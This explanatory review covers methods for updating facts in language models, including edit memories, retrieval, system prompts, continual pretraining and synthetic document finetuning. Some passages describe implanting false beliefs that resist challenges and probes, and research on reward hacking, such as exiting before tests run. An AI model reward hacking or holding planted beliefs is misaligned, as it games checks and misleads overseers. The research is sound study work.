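A larger radius would cover queries that the edit shouldn't affect. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues found in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) that the distances between a model's vectors often reflect shared words more than shared meaning. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". By the same logic, a radius wide enough to cover "America's head of state is" might also cover "The president of France is".

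Their remedy is a small network that moves the vectors before the comparison. If d is the distance between an edit and another query, training minimises

½d² for a rewording, and ½ max(0, m − d)² for a query the edit should not affect

This pulls rewordings towards the edit and pushes other queries at least a distance m away from it. Rizwan and colleagues found that unseen rewordings lay further from the edit than the training ones did, and unseen irrelevant queries lay closer. This makes the two harder to separate, so someone still has to choose how far each edit should reach. Unlike GRACE, the method also needs rewordings and lookalike queries to train on.

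WISE stores its edits in a copy of one feed-forward matrix. Let a be the neuron activations, W the original matrix and W′ the edited copy. The model uses the copy when

‖a(W′ − W)‖ > ε

where ε is the smallest value that any of the edited queries produced. Training makes this quantity large for edited queries and small for others. WISE generalised far better than GRACE because its edits are weights and not fixed replacements, but after 1,000 edits it had lost almost a quarter of them. The perfect locality scores come from zsRE's easy, unrelated questions.

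### Giving BERT a passage to read

Retrieval supplies the fact as ordinary text, which the model reads together with the query. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested this on LAMA with BERT-large, without further training. The relevant passages were the Wikipedia extracts that come with LAMA's facts. The retrieved passages were the top Wikipedia paragraphs found by a standard search program that matches words. The irrelevant passages were about a different subject with the same relation, so they contained a plausible wrong answer. The table gives precision at one, in percent.

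| Source | No passage | Irrelevant | Retrieved | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 9.5 | 40.8 | 78.0 |
| T-REx | 32.3 | 31.8 | 43.1 | 62.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 17.4 | 34.3 | 61.7 |
| Weighted average | 30.5 | 30.0 | 42.8 | 63.6 |

Giving BERT a relevant passage doubled its average score. On birth dates, which BERT hardly ever recalls unaided, the score rose from 1.4% to 98.1%. Finding the passage was the weak point, since many retrieved paragraphs did not contain the answer. On the T-REx dataset, retrieved paragraphs corrected 17.2% of BERT's answers but made 6.3% wrong that had been right.

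Irrelevant passages did almost no harm when a separator token stood between the passage and the query. Without the separator, Petroni and colleagues found that an irrelevant passage lowered the average score by 12.4 points. They suspect that BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage follows another, explains the difference. BERT's classifier for that task accepted at least 94% of the relevant passages as a match for the query, but only 10 to 14% of the irrelevant ones. Irrelevant passages did more harm to RoBERTa, which never trained on this task. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that BERT uses the classifier's output when it fills the blank.

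These results show that BERT can use a passage to supply a fact it lacks. They are weaker evidence that a passage can correct an outdated fact, because the passages came from Wikipedia, which BERT had trained on. Those passages seldom contradicted what BERT had learned, whereas a passage naming a new president would contradict it.

### Chatbots that don't search

Current chatbots can retrieve text by searching the web, but they don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. An automatic process determines when they search, and companies don't disclose how it works.

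A chatbot's decision about whether to search the web can go wrong. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. The model's knowledge cutoff was September 2024, and Wired called such answers expected behaviour. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

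That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one repeated question, and far more news coverage existed by the second attempt. Perplexity, another chatbot, which answers questions from web sources, provides some support. It had suggested that reports of the capture were probably misinformation, and a company spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer resources.

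Deciding whether to search is similar to the decision SERAC's classifier makes, but it is harder because a chatbot has no list of changed facts like the one SERAC uses. It has to decide whether its answer might be out of date before it has retrieved any evidence, and a stale fact looks the same as a current one. For questions about who holds an office, the safest rule would be to search every time.

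### Stating the fact in the prompt

In-context editing puts the correction just before the query, as in "The president of the United States is Donald Trump. The president of the United States is ___". Some versions, such as IKE, also search a memory for examples of similar edits and add them to the prompt. Rizwan and colleagues point out that this takes extra computation for every query, because other models have to find and rank the examples.

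Companies can do the same for all their users through the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it wrote that Donald Trump was the current president, having defeated Kamala Harris and taken office on 20 January 2025, and instructed the model not to mention this unless it was relevant. The prompt gave the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of January 2025, only days after the inauguration, so most of the training text about a sitting president would have named someone else. That is a likely reason Anthropic stated the fact outright.

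### When the text and the weights disagree

A correction in the prompt has to overcome the model's preference for the old answer. One can express this as a sum:

log(p_new / p_old) with the correction = log(p_new / p_old) without it + the effect of the correction

If BERT gives the old president 90% and the new one 1%, the correction has to raise the natural log of the new-to-old ratio by more than 4.5 to change the answer. In Kassner and Schütze's experiment with stray words, putting "Kiev?" in front of a query raised the ratio of Kiev to Moscow from about 0.7 to about 500, an increase of roughly 6.6 in the log. An effect of that size would be enough here, but not if BERT gave the old president 99.9% and the new one 0.01%, which would require about 9.2. The effect will differ from query to query, but these figures suggest why a fact that appeared very often in the training text, such as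 a long-serving president's name, may be hard to override.

BERT's tendency to pick up irrelevant words from its input is also a risk, because a correction that names the American president could lead BERT to give the same name when asked for the president of France.

Mitchell and colleagues tested what happens when an edit conflicts with the fact stored in the model. They used the same stored edits and the same kind of classifier as SERAC, but gave the edit to the original model instead of the second one (the row "Edit in the prompt"). Success on the ordinary questions fell from 98.6% to 48.7%. Since the classifier rarely missed a relevant edit on those questions, the original model must have failed to use the stated answer about half the time.

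This T5 model was trained to answer questions from memory, which partly explains why it ignored the prompt. SERAC's second model was smaller but was trained to use edits, and it almost always followed them. A chatbot trained to follow instructions and read search results should behave more like SERAC's second model. ChatGPT's correct answer about Maduro fits this, since the search results contradicted what a model with a 2024 cutoff would have learned.

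### Keeping the correction attached

With all these methods, the old answer comes back whenever the correction is missing. Someone who copies BERT's weights without GRACE's list gets the original errors. Anthropic's published system prompts apply to its own apps, not to its API, so a developer who builds on the same Claude model has to supply the president's name or a search tool. A system prompt also takes up space in every conversation, which becomes a problem when there are thousands of facts to correct.

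The old fact also remains available to anyone who can run the model without the correction. This hardly matters for a former president's name, but it is a serious problem if the aim is to remove private information, one of the uses Zhu and colleagues had in mind for editing.

A correction outside the weights is easy to inspect and undo. Deleting an entry from GRACE's list restores the model's earlier behaviour exactly, and replacing a sentence in a prompt takes seconds. This suits facts that will change again, such as who is president, as long as someone remembers to update the correction. A system prompt that still names the previous president would be as outdated as the weights, and the model would be more likely to repeat the error.

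## Updating a model with new text

A fact learned from training documents is stored in the model's weights and stays with the model, unlike a correction in a prompt or an external memory. The documents can be a recent copy of the web, which updates many facts at once, or a collection written about a single fact.

### A BERT trained on newer text

OLM (Online Language Modelling) was a project to keep releasing up-to-date language models whose knowledge would include recent events, such as a presidential election. The project trained its December 2022 model on that month's snapshots of Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model has RoBERTa's architecture, but its training took about as much computing power as the original BERT's, so the two are reasonably comparable. The project fine-tuned both on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, and averaged the scores, which are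 out of 100, over five runs.

| Test | Original BERT | OLM, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 58.9 | 28.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Same meaning, news sentences (MRPC, accuracy / F1) | 91.8 / 89.2 | 86.6 / 90.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 84.0 | 85.8 |
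| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| Implication, small set (RTE) | 63.0 | 63.9 |
| Pronoun reference (WNLI) | 40.0 | 46.5 |

The newer model did better on seven of the nine tests, mostly by a point or two. On CoLA, its score was less than half of BERT's, and OLM does not explain why. BERT's two MRPC figures may be swapped, since F1 is normally the higher of the two. If so, the newer model was slightly worse on MRPC too.

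None of these tests covers recent facts, so they do not show whether the model learned who was president. Its training text probably included this, because Joe Biden had been in office for almost two years by December 2022. The results do suggest that training on newer text did little harm to the model's performance, except on CoLA. Hugging Face's *Online Language Modelling* page lists models from October and December 2022 only, with the last updates in January 2023, so the regular releases seem to have stopped after a few months.

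### One month of the web after another

Continual pretraining keeps training an existing model on newer text, as the TimeLMs series did with tweets. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained next-word models with 1 and 3 billion weights on the first snapshot and then on each later one in chronological order.

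The danger is that the model forgets older text as it learns the new. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old text into each round of training. If a share α of the tokens in month t comes from the new snapshot, each earlier month supplies

(1 − α) / (t − 1)

of the total. Li and colleagues compared α = 1/2 with α = 1/t, which gives every month the same share.

Suppose that each month's pages name only that month's president, and that a new president takes office in month 101. With α = 1/2, the new name gets 50% of the mentions in training in month 101 and 55% in month 112. With α = 1/t, it gets 1% and 11%. Real snapshots also contain old pages, so the new name's share would be smaller under either rule.

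The next table gives results for the larger model after 440 billion tokens. Each figure is the model's average loss per token minus that of a reference model, which Li and colleagues trained from scratch on all the snapshots together. A difference of 0.08 means that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is about 8% higher. Some figures are negative because the reference model trained on only 220 billion tokens.

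| Training | Current month | Earlier months | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| New text, with smaller steps over time | −0.002 | 0.058 | 0.148 |
| Half new, half old (α = 1/2) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal share for every month (α = 1/t) | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.164 |
| α = 1/2, with smaller steps over time | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.154 |
| New model from scratch every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.163 |

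Training on new text alone gave the best results for the current month but caused the most forgetting. Training on a mix of half old and half new text removed nearly all of the forgetting, though the model learned slightly less from the new text. Li and colleagues also tried two methods that resemble the limits used in editing single facts. One penalises changes to the model's outputs and had no effect on forgetting. The other slows changes to weights that mattered for older text, and it reduced the forgetting figure for earlier months only from 0.082 to 0.055.

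With replay and smaller steps, continual training matched or beat the series of fresh models on almost every measure, using 2.6 times less computing power. It uses less only if an up-to-date model is needed throughout the eleven years. The seven fresh models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, but the last one used 220 billion, half as many as the continual run, so no computing power is saved by training on the months in order when someone needs a single update and has no recent model to start from.

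Replay is less useful for some kinds of knowledge. It improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995 whose older web pages are still useful. For PyTorch, released in 2016, replay made predictions worse, because much of the old text came from before PyTorch existed. The current president's name is more like PyTorch, since older pages are out of date.

Li and colleagues also measured the loss on names in Wikipedia passages, treating passages that had changed between snapshots separately from those that hadn't. Replay at α = 1/2 slightly worsened the current month's score on changed passages, from 0.026 to 0.029. Even on unchanged passages, taking smaller steps reduced forgetting more than replay did. The model's loss on a given month's passages was often lowest years after it had trained on that month's snapshot. Later snapshots apparently repeat most lasting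 facts, so a model doesn't have to remember them from the first time it sees them. The delay also suggests that a model may learn a new fact only weakly from one month of new text.

These are all measures of probability. Li and colleagues found accuracy tests too noisy to use at this scale, so their results don't show how often a changed fact became the model's first answer. The 1-billion-weight model forgot more than the larger one, and BERT-base, which has about a tenth as many weights as the 1-billion-weight model, might forget even more.

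### Why one sentence is not enough

It would take much less compute to change one fact by training on a sentence that states it. As the fine-tuning results showed, this easily changes the model's answer for that sentence, but the change may not carry over to other sentences. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, taught RoBERTa-base facts in one wording and then asked for them in others. For "___, who is from ___" the answer carried over in 35% of cases, and for "___ is from ___" in 20%.

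Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the cause using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained GPT-type models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and asked the same questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the text but had great difficulty answering the questions, with accuracy sometimes as low as zero. Larger models and different fine-tuning settings didn't help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies that differed in wording or sentence order.

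Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the models' internal vectors. Suppose Anya Forger's biography always gives her birthplace, then her university, then her employer. The model can learn to predict the employer from all the words before it, without connecting it to her name in particular. A question that contains only her name then lacks most of the cues the model learned to use. If the order and wording vary, her name is the only cue that is always present. Models trained on such varied biographies stored the facts almost entirely in the vectors at the name.

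Varied biographies of some people also improved the models' answers about people who had only one biography. Putting questions into the original training, instead of saving them for later, helped too. With questions about half of the people included from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

In the same paper, models like BERT could not answer such questions, no matter how varied the biographies were, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date. A president's surname meets this condition if it is in the model's vocabulary, but a full name may not.

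Rewording has limits too. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to learn the contents of 265 articles and short books. Training on repeated paraphrases soon stopped helping. Their alternative, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write about how each pair and each group of three are related in it. A document with 20 such items gives

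20 · 19 / 2 + 20 · 19 · 18 / 6 = 190 + 1,140 = 1,330 texts

In this way 1.3 million tokens of source text became 455 million, or about 350 tokens of new text for every original one. Accuracy on questions about the books rose by a roughly constant amount each time the quantity of text doubled. With the full amount, the model's accuracy improved by 80% as much as it would have if the source documents had been available while it answered.

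### Writing documents about one fact

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) applies this idea to a chosen fact, including one that contradicts what the model already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. For a new president, it might cover the election result, the inauguration, the vice president and the previous president. Such a description can answer questions that a fact triple alone does not.

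A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents and revises them once. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens. Generating these cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion weights, to predict the text of both.

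Each synthetic document also starts with a fixed marker that the model doesn't learn to produce. Without the marker and the web pages, the model mentioned the new fact where it didn't belong. After learning a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, it might mention Relyvrio when asked for advice on a career in health policy. The two precautions reduced these irrelevant mentions but didn't eliminate them.

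For most facts, the model began to give the new answer with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, varying the documents more made little difference on direct questions, where even paraphrases of the original description worked well. Variety mattered when the model had to use the fact in other tasks. Someone who only wants BERT to fill one blank may therefore need less variety than someone who wants a chatbot to reason with the new fact.

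### How deep the new facts went

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit. The prompt was the best of 20 written by another model. In most tests, a language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and unclear answers didn't count.

The first group of tests checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. SDF and prompting usually produced answers that fitted the false temperature, but AlphaEdit mostly did not.

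In the second group of tests, the researchers challenged the model by telling it that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, or having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while SDF models usually kept it and sometimes argued back. In a separate test on a reasoning model, letting it think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

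The third group examined internal vectors with probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most facts implanted by SDF or prompting as true. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart, each time leaving out the fact to be tested. These probes still identified most of the false facts, but they missed all the SDF facts about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model rejects the fact, because the probe could be detecting some other trace of synthetic text.

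The training failed mainly on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer was a good predictor of whether the training would work, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. A change of president doesn't contradict any law of nature, so it should be easier to teach, although a model that has read the old name very often may start with a low probability for the new one.

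The comparison with AlphaEdit is less relevant to a fact that short. AlphaEdit changes one object for one subject, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single-sentence claims. Some were awkward, such as one about the exact margin by which a Kansas constitutional amendment had passed. The result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story, but it is weaker evidence about how well AlphaEdit replaces one name with another.

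In tests on models with 1 to 72 billion weights, SDF worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones. All of them were next-word models, and the smallest was about nine times the size of BERT-base.

### Consistency and credibility

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of a document help a model learn from it. They started with poor documents, which contradicted the description in places and contained gaps such as "[Name Here]", and had a language model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the description helped a great deal, as did stating the fact more directly, but making them realistic mattered much less.

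Rewriting the final documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer, so the cause is uncertain.

One possible reason is that the training loss has no term for whether a source is reliable. Contradictory documents, however, lead the model to split probability between two answers, as when old and new articles name different presidents. A model could still learn to discount unreliable sources if that helped it predict text, but there was little sign of this here.

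Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this reduced the effect of training only for the most implausible facts. The model could identify the documents as false when asked about them, yet training on them still changed its answers. If ordinary training works the same way, an article that repeats a misconception to correct it might also help to teach it. However, training on chats whose instructions told the model to pretend that the facts were true did not implant them.

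### Follow-ups in 2026

Two later studies found narrower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in other tasks. The result differs from the cake example, perhaps because an attitude to factory farming has less definite consequences than an oven temperature.

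*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines what happens when training continues after SDF, using the example of reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program exit before any test has run. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack without becoming worse in other ways.

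The model passed tests of belief adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including the debates. But after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for a model that had never seen the documents. Stating the same idea in the prompt during the later training prevented the increase. SDF worked as intended when the documents created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF is better at adding associations than at overriding existing ones, and suggest that their documents may have strengthened the link they were meant to break.

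Replacing a president's name also overrides an association, but a much simpler one. Jose and Stastny didn't test how well such facts persist through further training. Their result is mainly a warning about the tests, because a model can pass all of them and still respond to later training in the opposite way from what its answers suggest.

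## Whether an edited fact holds up in use

Suppose someone edits a language model in January 2021 to change its answer for the U.S. president from Trump to Biden. Several related answers should also change, and others should stay the same.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president? | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| Who is the president's spouse? | Melania Trump | Jill Biden |
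| Who is the vice president? | Mike Pence | Kamala Harris |
| Who was the previous president? | Barack Obama | Donald Trump |
| Who was president in 2019? | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |
| What is the capital? | Washington | Washington |

The rows below the first are the edit's ripple effects, the other facts that ought to change, or stay, when someone edits one fact.

### When the model writes its own answer

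Even the first row is less secure than many reliability scores suggest. Editing studies often score next-word models with teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along. If the answer to question x has tokens y₁ to y_N, then

score = (1/N) × (number of positions i where the top prediction after x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ is yᵢ)

Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with one token per word, and the edited model would have begun with "Marie". The program marks that word wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. The model scores 67% for an answer it would not have written on its own. The test also ends after the third word, so it misses anything the model would have added.

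*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of test with ordinary question answering. The researchers collected 19,249 questions from three widely used datasets and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. In their more realistic test, an instruction comes before the question, the model writes until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer. The table shows reliability for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, with one edit at a time.

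| Method | Usual test (%) | Free writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |

The average for free writing is 38.5%. The choice of questions explains little of the drop, because average reliability across three models also fell from 96% to 44% on the older zsRE questions.

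Teacher forcing mattered less than cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. On Llama 3, with no instruction before the question, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model write past the length of the correct answer lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8% and fine-tuning's from 100% to 20.2%. Some of the failures would not mislead anyone, as when a model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. In others, the extra text made a correct answer wrong, as when "April 1st" became "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Adding an instruction before the question did the most harm to GRACE, which applies an edit only to inputs very close to the original one.

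Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. When the three models then wrote freely, those edited by fine-tuning gave the new answer to 40.5% of the questions on average. ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2% on any model, and the other methods never exceeded 19.5%.

A test in which BERT fills a single blank avoids these scoring problems, because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply and BERT cannot keep writing after the answer. A one-word edit to BERT is therefore easier to check, but the test does not cover the other rows of the table.

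### The president's spouse

*MQuAKE* tests edits with questions built from chains of two to four Wikidata facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. In one example, the edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, and the model is then asked who is married to the prime minister. Answering takes two facts, the prime minister's name and the name of that person's spouse.

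Part of the test uses invented edits. The rest consists of 1,868 questions based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023 in who holds a position. The test keeps only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall, so the model had the other facts it needed. Each question comes in three wordings and counts as correct if the model answers any of them correctly. The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent. "Recalled" is the share of edited facts the model gave when asked directly, and "steps" means that the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning.

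| Method | Invented: recalled | Invented: chain | Invented: chain, steps | Real: recalled | Real: chain | Real: chain, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

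Before any edits, GPT-J correctly answered only about a third of the questions that depended on who held an office, even though it could recall each fact separately. After ROME's edits, it could name every new officeholder but answered almost none of these questions correctly.

ROME's design suggests two possible reasons. It ties the edit to the name "United Kingdom", which doesn't appear in a question about "the British Prime Minister". And even if the edit takes effect, the model may produce the new name in such a late layer that few layers remain to look up the spouse. Writing out the steps would help with the second problem, because once "Rishi Sunak" is in the text, the model can process the name from its first layer. The improvement for ROME and MEND fits this explanation, though MEMIT gained much less.

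*MQuAKE* also proposes an alternative, MeLLo, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model splits the question into simpler ones and answers each from memory. A search program then finds the most similar fact in a list of edits, and the model checks whether that fact contradicts its answer. With one edit in the list, GPT-J correctly answered 85.9% of the questions about real changes. When the list held the edits for all 1,868 questions, GPT-J correctly answered 30.7%, while the larger GPT-3.5 correctly answered 85.5%. MeLLo therefore needs both a search that finds the right edit and a model that can follow its instructions.

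### Other consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" to this field. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, uses about 5,000 edits to test what follows logically from an edit, questions that combine it with a second fact, other names for the subject, and related facts that should stay the same. For instance, if a model learns that someone is Johnny Depp's son, it should also name that person as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. ROME, MEMIT and MEND did not consistently change the other facts that an edit should affect. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests typically stay within one or two steps of the edited fact in a knowledge graph, so they don't cover more distant effects.

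The prompt also has an advantage when the consequence is a matter of common sense. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models a one-sentence definition of something and tested what they could infer from it. For example, a model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror serial should complete "Dracula makes me feel ___" with "scared" rather than "athletic". The test has 170 handwritten sentences, each with a list of possible answers.

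A harder test measures GPT-2 XL's perplexity on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about things that first appeared between January 2020 and September 2021. Lower perplexity is better. The last column of the table covers 152 easier sentences whose missing words appear in the definition itself.

| Method | Handwritten (% right) | Wikipedia (perplexity) | Wikipedia, easier (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 32.9 | 42.8 | 31.0 |
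| Fine-tuning on the definition | 62.9 | 39.4 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 54.3 | – | – |
| Definition in the prompt | 64.1 | 26.6 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated definition in the prompt | 26.5 | 56.3 | 37.1 |

On the handwritten sentences, fine-tuning did almost as well as the prompt. On Wikipedia sentences it helped much less, except where the answer was in the definition. Onoe and colleagues conclude that these updates mostly help when the new sentence shares words with the definition. MEND made GPT-Neo, another next-word model, worse at predicting the Wikipedia sentences, raising its perplexity from 38.8 to 48.6.

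The unrelated definition tests whether any extra text would have helped. It made GPT-2 XL perform worse, so that model's gain must come from the content of the right definition. For T5, an unrelated definition lowered perplexity on the Wikipedia sentences from 17.0 to 15.8 and the right one lowered it to 12.4, so only part of the gain from the right definition is due to the new information.

These updates used a single sentence. Slocum and colleagues found that training on thousands of synthetic documents carried over better to related tasks, though it took far more computation.

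Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, use the American president as their opening example, and say that the answers about the president's spouse and vice president should change with it. Their program builds a knowledge graph from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and searches it for rules. One such rule is that a married couple usually has the same citizenship:

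spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

A language model then writes questions from the rules. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large produced the largest gap between scores on edited facts and scores on these questions. The fine-tuned model scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer on edited facts and 0.5 on the questions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. After editing with ROME, none of the three GPT-2 models gave any exactly correct answers about the edited facts from MQuAKE, and a failed edit has no consequences to test. Editing Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons led to a higher score on the supposed consequences (18.5) than on the edited facts themselves (4.7). Some questions, such as one that asks for the astronomer Carl Sagan's occupation, don't seem to depend on an edit at all. Scores on these questions measure GPT-2's knowledge rather than whether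 an edit has spread.

### The former president and the capital

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, distinguish correcting an error from updating an outdated fact. If a model has someone's birthplace wrong, the old answer can be discarded. If the president has changed, the old answer is still true of earlier years. When they used MEMIT to change GPT-J's answer from Trump to Biden, the model gave Biden as the current president but still gave Obama, rather than Trump, as the former one. It also gave the current president's term as "2017 to now", assigning Trump's start date to Biden.

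The test used 8,820 sequences of facts that change over time, all containing a fact that GPT-J could recall. Some questions give the years, as in "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?", and others use words such as "previous". After a single ROME edit, the model answered 99.99% of dated questions about the new fact correctly, but only 2.4% of dated questions about the old one. When questions used words such as "previous" instead of dates, accuracy on the old fact was 1.6%. MEMIT's results were nearly the same.

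Yin and colleagues added years to the sentences used for editing, but this did not help. That is unsurprising for ROME, whose key reflects only the subject, so the same edit affects the answers for both 2019 and 2021.

One remedy is to edit both the old and new facts with their dates, and also to edit the dates, so that the model completes "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" with "2017 to 2021". With ROME, this raised accuracy on dated questions about the old fact to 20.3% and barely changed accuracy on the new one. With MEMIT, accuracy on the old fact rose to 30.3%, but accuracy on the new one fell from 99.7% to 86.4%. With either method, the model still got most questions about the old fact wrong. Keeping a sequence of several presidents is harder still. After a series of ROME edits to the same fact, the model correctly answered only 0.3% of dated questions about the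 earlier facts, or 15.9% with the remedy.

The capital should not change at all, but an edit can disturb facts that have no logical connection to it. Baser and colleagues tried to predict which facts are at risk before anyone makes the edit. For each fact they take the vector h at the last token of the subject, from one of the middle layers that editing methods usually change, and compute

similarity(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

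They compared this with how much the model's output for fact j changed after an edit to fact i, using five editing methods on three models. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92. For an older method, which compares the gradients for the two facts, the correlations were between 0.31 and 0.69. The 1,000 pairs of facts were chosen to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations, so the newer method may predict less well for pairs chosen at random.

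On this measure, the facts about the president and the capital of the United States should be close together because both vectors come from the same name, so an edit to one could well affect the other. Even a large change in the output for the capital might not change the answer, though, because "Washington" may have been far more probable than any alternative.

### Whether the old fact is still there

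An edited model that never names Trump may still hold the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a way to bring such facts back without knowing them. They trained a mask K, a table of zeros and ones the same size as the edited matrix Ŵ, and replaced the matrix with

Ŵ ⊙ K

so that each zero removes one weight. The same mask had to work for thousands of different edits. Training minimised

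β · KL(original model, masked model) + max(0, share removed − limit) + max(0, log p(new) − log p(old) + δ)

The first term, a KL term weighted by β, keeps the model's general behaviour close to the original. The second penalises removing too many weights. The third becomes zero once the old answer is more probable than the new one by a margin δ.

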